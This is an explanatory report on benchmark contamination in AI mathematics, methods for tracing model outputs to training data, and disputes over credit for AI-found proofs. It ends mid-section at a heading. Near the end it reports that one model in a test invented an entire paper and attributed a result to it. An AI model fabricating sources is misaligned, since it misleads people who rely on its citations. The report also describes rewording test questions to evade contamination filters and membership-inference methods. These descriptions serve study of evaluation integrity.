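News stories and company announcements tend to quote the highest score, which here is GPT-5.5's 98 percent. That model came out after the contest, so it could have seen the problems, though it probably didn't need to, since GPT-5.4 had done almost as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 74 percent is better evidence of progress because that model was already public before the contest. Even that score is about 15 times the best result of the year before.

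### What testing on release day rules out

A model whose weights were final before a contest can't have learned that contest's problems or official solutions in training, unless somebody leaked them early. This is the main strength of testing models on the day the problems are released, and it doesn't depend on having access to the training data.

Testing models on a new contest doesn't rule out that they have seen older versions of the same problems, as AIME 2025 showed. Researchers also have to switch off web search, since people may post solutions within minutes. Companies run commercial models on their own computers and could update them between the contest and the test. Balunovic and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they usually tested models within hours or days, and companies need much longer to train on new material.

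The protection also applies only to models that existed when the contest was held. A contest that provided a clean test in February can be in the training data of a model released in the autumn. People still use old contests, though. In September 2026, *USA* (2026), a paper about training language agents, used AIME 2025, but noted that a recent contest reduces the risk only for models whose training data ended before it.

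Even if none of a contest's problems appeared in its training data, a model can still use standard techniques from its training, which included far more worked examples than any student has read. A high score shows that the model can choose and combine what it has learned, as a good student does, but every contest problem, like those in the tests of rediscovery, has a known solution.

### Clean tests in late 2026

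Researchers no longer treat AIME 2024 or MATH-500 as uncontaminated for models released after them. *Soohak* (2026), which introduces a set of research-level problems curated by mathematicians, warns that tests made from public exams are vulnerable to contamination and that contaminated scores can greatly overstate how well a model handles new problems. Its own problems were still unpublished in May 2026. Keeping problems private protects a test but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Balunovic and colleagues add that the owners of a private test can give some companies access and not others.

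Other tests use obscure problems or a steady supply of new ones. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* uses 32 problems from the first stage of the Turkish mathematics olympiad, held on 16 May 2026, after every model in the study had been released publicly. The researchers could find the problems only in the organiser's PDF. The MathArena team takes questions from the abstracts of new research papers and updates the set every month. A language model and then a person check each question, including whether its answer follows from earlier work. GPT-5.5 answered 74 percent of these questions correctly without web search.

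AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 are still uncontaminated tests for models finalized before those contests, but they no longer distinguish the best models from one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on both. The team had also collected 12 especially hard problems from 2025 contests, which four leading models had failed on every attempt. The best score on these has since risen to 80 percent, but some of that rise could come from memory, because newer models may have trained on the published solutions.

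No one seems to have published a measurement of how much contamination raises the scores of the leading models of late 2026. The gaps of 10 to 20 percent on AIME 2024 and the falls on altered problems come from models of 2024 and 2025. The effect on ordinary contests is probably small now, because a model that can solve 97 percent of new problems could gain at most three percentage points from having seen the problems before. On tests where models still fail most problems, a few leaked answers could raise a score a lot. Measuring the effect properly would require searching the training data, which most developers don't release.

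## Can an answer be traced back to the training data?

Researchers can trace some of a model's answers to its training data, but usually only if they have the data, which most developers don't release. Even with the data, a text search misses proofs that are worded differently, and estimates of which documents shaped an answer are rough. Methods that need only the model have mostly done little better than guessing when the training set was large.

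### Searching trillions of words

The simplest method is to search the training data for passages that also appear in the answer. Scanning trillions of words for every query would take too long, so the software builds an index beforehand. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens of public text.

It uses a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to the end. Their toy example, the string "aabaca", has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffix array lists their starting positions in that order, which are 6, 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5.

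Any phrase in the text begins some suffix, and alphabetical order puts suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to one another. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching 5 trillion entries takes a little over 40 steps. The index needs 7 bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes. Counting how often a phrase occurred in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

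OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses such an index to compare a model's answer with all of the model's training data. It works for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The data for one of these models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). For each position in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage within a sentence that also occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

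An OLMo model correctly answered a combinatorics problem from the 2024 AIME. OLMoTrace found one step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. Many textbooks contain this calculation, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen the problem. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. A long match with unusual wording would be much better evidence of copying.

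A search for matching text can completely miss a reworded proof. Suppose the training data contain Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, beginning "Suppose there are only finitely many primes. Multiply them together and add 1." A model writes, "Assume that the primes form a finite list. Take the product of all of them, then add 1." The argument is the same, but the longest run of words the two share is "add 1", which must occur in a huge number of documents unrelated to primes.

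Renaming variables is sometimes enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match and left short fragments that many programs share, so for passages of more than 15 tokens the true source often no longer ranked first. A proof that uses k where its source used n would cause the same difficulty.

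### Reworded test problems

Developers use similar text matching to keep test problems out of training data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that rewording easily defeats it. They had a language model reword test questions until a filter no longer flagged them. For example, a question in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, originally began "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and was reworded to begin "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

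They then trained Meta's Llama 2 on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-weight version's score on the original GSM-8K questions rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent, close to the 100 percent it reached after training on the originals. In a separate check on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a filter that looks for shared runs of ten words caught none of the reworded questions.

This was an extreme case, because the training set contained a rewording of every test question. But Yang and colleagues also found accidental rewordings in real datasets. They searched for training texts with a similar meaning, then asked GPT-4 whether each pair was the same problem. In the MATH collection, 79 of the 5,000 test problems had a reworded version among the training problems, even though the two sets are kept separate. One test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and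 the training version asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search of this kind on the training data for Olmo 3, a later OLMo model. They searched 1 percent of the initial training data and all of the later training data. They counted a training example as a duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the problem. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Seven standard filters together would have removed only about 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1 percent of the MBPP ones.

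They also tested whether such duplicates help models solve other problems. They wrote four variants of each problem in half of MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed them into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test than the same models trained without the variants. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model's score fell during training. The gains mostly didn't extend to a related test, but this is weak evidence that the model had learned only the style of MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test. The results show that leaked test problems can improve a model's score on problems that didn't leak.

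Some developers now use a language model in their filters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, describes one that judges the closest matches and can label them as paraphrase or "method leakage". It found severe contamination in about 3 percent of the pairs it examined. Other developers still match text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for shared runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that the search will miss a paraphrased or translated test question.

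Developers use these filters to protect test scores. They have no similar reason to remove research papers, so even a perfect filter of this kind wouldn't stop a model from reproducing a published proof.

### Judging from the model's probabilities

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A model should generally give higher probabilities to the tokens of a text it was trained on. One method, Min-K%, uses only the tokens with the lowest probabilities. The reasoning, as *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, is that an unfamiliar text is likely to contain a few words with very low probabilities, and a familiar one is less likely to.

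For a text x made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the score is

Min-K%(x) = (1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a token based on the tokens before it. The sum covers only the m tokens with the lowest probabilities, which make up K percent of the text. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a text has ten tokens and K is 20, so only two tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the score is about −2.0. If they are 0.01 and 0.002, it is about −5.4. With a threshold of −4, the method would classify only the first text as training data. But a routine proof by induction consists largely of stock phrases, so it could easily get a high score even if the model had never seen it.

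Researchers usually measure such methods by their AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of about 0.51 for Min-K% on a medical language model.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. The models had up to 12 billion weights and were trained on a large public collection called the Pile. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. One reason is that the models were trained on a huge number of texts but only a few times on each, so each text had little effect. Another is that texts inside and outside the collection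 often resemble each other. If a theorem appears in a hundred sets of lecture notes and sixty of them are in the training data, the model will predict the text of the other forty almost as well.

Stronger methods compare the model with reference models whose training data the researchers control. The comparison corrects for proofs that any model would predict well. If the tested model predicts a proof much better than the reference models do, the proof is more likely to have been in its training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to apply one of the strongest methods to models with up to a billion weights. It worked better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings (guessing scores 0.5).

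A reference model helps more when the contamination is heavy. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a trial of detection methods on a model that researchers had deliberately trained on problems from six tests, including olympiad and AIME problems, and then trained further with rewards. Methods without a reference model, including one that checks whether the model can complete a problem from its beginning, averaged AUCs between 0.47 and 0.57. A method with a reference model reached 0.88. The reference model should be as similar as possible to the model being checked but must not have seen the problems, and outsiders rarely have one that suits a commercial system.

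A more reliable test works on a whole file of problems. Researchers compare the probability a model gives to the published order of the problems with the probabilities it gives to 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a one in a hundred chance of coming out as the most probable. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test can't detect problems that reached the training data one at a time or reworded. It also can't be used on a single proof, because the steps of a proof have to stay in order.

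### Estimating the influence of a document

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts a document z. If z gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights become

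θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where N is the number of documents. Let f(θ) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its answer. The influence of z is the rate at which f changes as ε increases from zero:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇f measures how the answer's log-probability responds to small changes in the model's weights, and ∇L measures how the document's loss responds to them. The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. A positive influence means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more probable.

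For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss for a number z is (θ − z)²/2. The best θ is the average, 5. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so extra weight on 9 raises θ at a rate of 4. Leaving 9 out corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ would fall to 5 − 4/3, or about 3.7. It would actually fall to 3, the average of 2 and 4. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the drop, because removing a third of the data isn't a small change. Removing one document among billions is a much smaller change, but the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

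*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. It ranked 5 million training documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved simple tasks, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation.

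The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though other documents in the sample contained some of the answers or their intermediate steps.

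The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended instead to show the procedure. For all 20 slope questions on the larger model, and 16 of the 20 on the smaller one, the 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. This was mostly not true of the factual questions. The models also relied less on any single document for mathematics than for facts.

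Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample left out most of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents with the exact answers that the models relied on. They consider this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant and partly because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Their analysis also left out the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

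A newer experiment gives more reason for caution about the rankings. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that should teach a particular fact or rule of grammar. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly for answers that the model got right only when it had trained on them. For facts, at most 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both of the names involved, such as Paris and France, and many of the others mentioned only one. The method worked much better for some rules of grammar, where up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were relevant.

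Removing the sentences also had little effect on how accurately the models answered questions. A model trained on Wikipedia correctly answered multiple-choice questions about 20.5 percent of the facts that Wikipedia covered well enough. Without the relevant sentences, the figure was 17.3 percent. So a model can give a correct answer even if researchers have removed the obvious source. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the results may not carry over to those.

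### What this implies for a proof by a known method

The work of Ruis and colleagues suggests that a model can apply a familiar method to a new problem without having stored that problem's solution. If this also holds for research mathematics, a proof by a known method need not come from the paper it most resembles. For instance, a model could learn to use the Chevalley–Warning theorem from many textbooks and then arrive at Alon's argument about cliques without drawing on his paper.

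Many documents explain how to find the slope of a line, while a specialised proof technique may appear in only three papers. Learning a technique from so few sources could be closer to remembering a fact, and nobody seems to have measured how training documents influence proofs of this kind. It is also debatable when a shared method counts as a leak. Ruis and colleagues treat a document that shows how to calculate a slope as evidence of general learning, but Spiesberger and colleagues would count a document that supplies the one trick a problem needs as a duplicate. In both cases the method came from other people, and whoever publishes the proof should credit them.

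### Recall and reasoning inside a model

Other researchers look for differences between recall and reasoning in a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes at each step as it processes text. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single weighted sum of these numbers, called a direction, separates questions that require reasoning from questions that require recalling a fact. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) sets out a stricter test, in which researchers disrupt the parts of a model that seem responsible for recall and check whether it can still reason.

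This research doesn't yet help much with mathematical proofs. A signal that distinguishes "What is the capital of France?" from an algebra problem identifies the type of question, and a question that asks for a proof is a reasoning question even if the model has memorized the answer. Most proofs also combine recall and reasoning. Before using such a signal as evidence, researchers would have to test it on proofs they know a model has memorized and comparable ones they know it hasn't.

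### Why outsiders can't trace most commercial models

The methods differ in what they require.

| Method | What researchers need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match search | Training data | Misses rewording |
| Search by meaning, with a model as judge | Training data | Misses some duplicates, and is costly for a full training set |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and sometimes reference models | Often close to guessing for large training sets |
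| Influence functions | Training data and weights | Rough estimates, usually for a sample of documents |
| Internal signals | Weights | Separate types of question, not sources |

Outsiders don't have the training data or weights of closed models such as GPT-5, and companies often don't reveal the probability the model assigns to each token in a text that a user supplies. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the developer's account of where a result came from or on indirect evidence, such as publication dates and tests with altered or incomplete problems. The Aletheia study found that even access to a system's logs may not show where a result came from.

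A developer could sometimes partly answer this question by searching its own training data. Finding Alon's paper in GPT-5's training data would show that the model could have learned the proof there, but not that it did. A search that found no exact match would be weaker evidence, because a survey or lecture notes could contain the same argument in other words.

Developers also have little incentive to let others inspect their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the problems in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team had reported scores on that test and has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the overlap only because the team had published its data, and they warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than models whose data outsiders cannot check.

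## What if the earlier work was unpublished?

A literature search can't find earlier work that exists only as an unpublished draft, a private chat or a rumour, and outsiders usually can't determine whether an AI system drew on it. Three disputes over such work arose in August and September 2026. Two concern OpenAI's mathematics, and the third concerns an enzyme system that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover. Nobody has shown publicly that private work reached the model in either OpenAI case, although OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour about two mathematicians prompted one of the projects.

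These disputes mix three questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the unpublished work enter the model's training data or its input? | Account settings, the company's record of which chats it used for training, and full logs of prompts and searches |
| Did knowing or believing that a solution existed guide the effort? | Dated internal messages about the rumour, the first prompts, and records of when staff changed direction |
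| Who was first? | Dated drafts and Lean files, emails to colleagues, and public release dates |

A company might hear only that somebody has solved a problem, and its model might then find a proof without using any of that person's work. The rumour would have guided the effort, but the model would still have found the proof itself, and the other researcher would still have been first. When José Penadés asked Google whether its AI co-scientist had access to his computer, he was asking only about the model's input.

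### How a private chat could reach a later model

What a user types into a chatbot can affect a later model if the company trains on the conversation. According to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*, OpenAI's terms allow it to train on what people enter through individual accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, unless they opt out. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts or its API.

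People also read some conversations. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports on a 404 Media investigation into contractors who read whole ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors don't see users' names, and OpenAI tries to filter out personal details first. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also has people review conversations, but only from users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models.

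Removing names does little to protect an unpublished idea, because a lemma is just as useful without its author's name. But one person's chats are a tiny part of the training data, and models usually retain little from text that appears in it only once or twice. An idea could therefore reach a model under the default terms, but those terms aren't evidence that any particular idea did.

### Ten results and a non-sofic group

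On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least a decade. OpenAI released 249 pages of manuscripts, the model's accounts of its reasoning, and complete Lean proofs of all ten results (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Liu notes that researchers in the field then said that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

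The best-documented complaint concerns the first known example of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations (reorderings) of finitely many points can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. In such an imitation, combining two permutations gives the right result at nearly every point, and the permutation for each operation except "do nothing" moves nearly every point.

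The whole numbers under addition are sofic, for example. If n points are arranged on a circle, each number k can be represented by shifting every point k places. These shifts imitate addition, since a shift by 2 followed by a shift by 3 is exactly a shift by 5. Any given shift other than 0 moves every point if n is large enough. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and nobody had found a group that is not sofic.

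Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Dresden University of Technology, says that he and a colleague there had spent months using ChatGPT to work on the expander matching problem and on extensions of his research with Gabor Kun. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI soon after the announcement. He asked whether the chats had entered the training data and whether the system could have accessed them while working on the proof. Thom quotes a one-line reply from Sellke saying that this had not happened.

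Thom argues that the reply dealt only with direct access to the chats. He now calls it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He doesn't claim to have proof that OpenAI used his work, but he wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts by 10 September.

Thom switched off training on his chats on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. That setting doesn't cover earlier conversations, and users can't check how the company applies it. Astra's route also surprised him, because most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games to the approach he had developed with Kun.

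But Astra could have found that approach in print. Scientific American reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers, one published in 2016 and the other, which Thom coauthored, in 2019. OpenAI acknowledged that the result relied heavily on earlier work by Thom and Kun, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge. An unfashionable route would also have been cheap to try. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

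The choice of route is therefore only weak evidence that Astra had learned from the chats. A lemma, an unusual notation or a mistake that appears in both Thom's chats and OpenAI's manuscript, but nowhere in print, would be much stronger evidence. Thom can search his chat history for this comparison, but only OpenAI can say whether those chats were in the training data.

Another complaint about the ten results is easier to assess because the earlier work was published, so anyone can compare it with the new result. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reports that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere packing result relied on his 2016 paper. OpenAI said it would make updates "consistent with standard academic practice".

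### A singularity with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who can determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (resistance to flowing) and f an outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow without an outside force always stays smooth, while in C and D, a flow can break down under some smooth force.

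C and D are hard because the force must be smooth. One can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and then solve the equations for f, but f will usually become infinite too. The simpler equation y′ = y² + f shows the difficulty. If y = 1/(1 − t)², then y′ = 2/(1 − t)³ and y² = 1/(1 − t)⁴, so f must become infinite at t = 1. If y = 1/(1 − t), then y′ and y² both equal 1/(1 − t)², so y becomes infinite without any force. For a fluid, the large terms must cancel in a similar way and leave a smooth force.

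On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced an unreleased model's proof of statements C and D. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, points out that this leaves open the better-known question of what happens without a force. Liu adds that people disputed whether the Lean statement faithfully captures the informal one.

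About 12 hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved several closely related problems. Their results included a singularity for the Euler equations with a smooth force, but not one for the Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration with no official involvement from either employer. They used several AI models, including Claude and models from OpenAI, and he says they put all their drafts into Codex.

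| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain the forced Euler result | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its new model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and starts its project | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
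| 5 September | OpenAI's agents arrive at the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check, and the two sides talk | Both |

### What the rumour could have told OpenAI

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after it had heard something. According to OpenAI, this was a rumour that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved, and the company realized only later that it related to Buckmaster and Alpöge. The rumour was wrong, at least about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved Navier–Stokes. It still led to a large effort by OpenAI, which put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

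The parties disagree about whether OpenAI learned anything more useful, such as which version of the problem to attack. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else who was approaching the prize problem through a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would not find that approach in a few days. When he heard that OpenAI's proof was for the forced equations, he took it as a warning sign.

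OpenAI gives another explanation. It says it assigned agents to all the open prize problems, with separate groups for A and B and for C and D. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity for the unforced Euler equations. That result persuaded staff to move agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group grew to around 10,000. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

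If this is accurate, the agents could have reached the forced version because they were trying every version. Being free to choose the force also makes a singularity easier to construct, so it isn't surprising that C and D were solved before the unforced case. But the account also describes a good deal of human steering, so the original prompts alone can't settle the question. The later prompts, with their dates, would show when the effort shifted to the forced equations and who or what caused the shift.

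The similarity between the methods is also inconclusive. Scientific American reports that Bubeck said the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Its Navier–Stokes proof did follow a similar method to theirs. But according to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier constructions used rough forces, and Buckmaster and Alpöge made the forces smooth.

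The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found that strategy themselves. They exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. The first mention of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in those messages, and the page or prompt that led to it, would be good evidence of where the strategy came from.

### The Codex drafts

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, according to his account quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He asked again about training and got no answer. "I do not know whether our data was used", he wrote, adding that he was not accusing anyone.

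OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The following evening, the company told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. Awan reports that OpenAI added this to its announcement, and concludes that there is no basis for saying OpenAI trained on the unpublished proof.

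That is a fair reading of the public evidence. The two months include mid-August, when Buckmaster and Alpöge found their Euler proof, so the denial covers the most valuable drafts. It doesn't cover prompts from earlier in the project, which Buckmaster says had been going slowly for most of a year, and it doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the quoted statement why it is now certain. The reason could be an opt-out or a type of account whose data OpenAI doesn't use for training, and either would be easy to document.

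### Who was first

Priority is clearer because the teams proved different theorems. Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI was first to release a proof for forced Navier–Stokes. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the underlying strategy before either team.

The two sides describe their talks on 6 September differently. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and wanted to recognise the pair's priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says that one proposal was for him to write a paper on OpenAI's result without Alpöge, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name removed. The talks took place after OpenAI's agents had found the proof, so neither account can show where the proof came from.

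Some of the criticism doesn't depend on the data, and would apply even if the model worked out every step itself. Liu asks mathematicians not to use AI systems to scoop other people's work, and on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) objected to a company doing this based on a rumour. One reply is that nobody owns a famous open problem, and mathematicians have always raced each other. But few of them could put 10,000 agents on a problem within days of hearing that somebody else was close.

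In November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a singularity can form in a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. Liu reports that, when he wrote, nobody had independently checked the proof and the two mathematicians had not released its numerical part.

### An enzyme system studied in Copenhagen

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. That month, The New York Times reported that a Copenhagen group said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

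The Copenhagen group, unlike Thom and Buckmaster, says that its own members gave its findings to Claude. That alone would not connect the findings with Anthropic's result. If the group shared them as part of the same project, the findings were in Claude's input, and the discovery rests partly on the group's work. If it shared them in separate conversations, the findings could have reached Anthropic's project only through training, the company's staff or some other contact. The group's chat history would show what it told Claude and when, and Anthropic's logs would show what Claude had received before it proposed the enzyme system.

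The group's four years of study don't necessarily mean that it had already found what Anthropic announced. Dated laboratory notebooks and drafts could show how far the group had got. Both accounts could be true if Claude added something to the group's existing findings.

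## How should a claim of novelty be checked before it is credited?

Before crediting an AI system with a new result, people should establish exactly what the result states, search for it using different terminology, compare the proof with the closest published ones and ask specialists. If they find no earlier solution, they can say that they know of none, and they should describe the search so that others can judge it. A formal proof doesn't replace any of these checks. People who design tests can avoid much of this work by choosing the problems carefully.

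### Fixing the statement

The first step is to write down exactly what the proof establishes, with every definition and condition. Otherwise a search may find a paper that doesn't settle the question, or miss one that does. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia often misread technical terms because nobody had given it the conventions used on Bloom's site. For example, "convolution" can mean a sum over pairs of numbers that add up to n or multiply to n.

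It also helps to go back to where the question first appeared. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as worded on Bloom's site, which had copied the wording accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper. A literature search for the misstated version would have found nothing, so the solution would have looked new even though it didn't answer the question Erdős had in mind.

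### Searching by content

The next step is to search for the statement itself, in several forms. Keywords are unreliable for this, as problem 515 showed. Bubeck and colleagues consider GPT-5's main strength in such searches to be its ability to follow concepts instead of words. In one of their examples, a search that started from density estimation and convex geometry led to multi-objective optimization, a field with a different vocabulary.

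A person can help by restating the result before searching. For the codes that Guruswami and Gopalan studied, "no member is a clique" means the same as "no two members differ by a clique", because the sum of two members is also a member. Alon's question about families of graphs uses the second version, so a search for the first among papers on error-correcting codes could easily miss his paper. The searcher should also try more general versions and the opposite statement, and should search in other languages, since the answer to problem 1043 depended on a paper in German.

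The search should then check papers that cite the one that posed the question, because anyone who answered it on purpose probably cited that paper. This would miss people who answered it by accident. Their work is more likely to be related to the papers that the AI's proof relies on, so the search should also trace citations to and from those papers. For problem 1089, Aletheia cited a 1983 paper, and the answer was in that paper's 1981 predecessor.

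The next places to search are competition archives and subject databases, because research papers seldom cite them. The contest question that matched problem 397 was on a forum for students. Some databases allow searches without words. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, for instance, identifies 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 as the number of ways to choose half of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 things, whatever the searcher calls these numbers. Chemists can similarly search by a compound's structure or the proportions of its elements.

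It can also help to ask several models, each in a new conversation, whether a solution already exists. A model that has just produced a proof still has that exchange in its input, and Bubeck and colleagues warn that GPT-5 can ardently defend its mistakes. GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper only when Guruswami and Gopalan asked in a new conversation. Models from different companies have different training data and search tools, so one may find a paper that another misses.

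People have to look up every reference a model supplies. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unpublished research questions, and one model invented an entire paper and attributed the result to it. Anyone who uses a model to check an unpublished result should also choose a service that keeps no copy of the conversation.

### Comparing proofs and asking people

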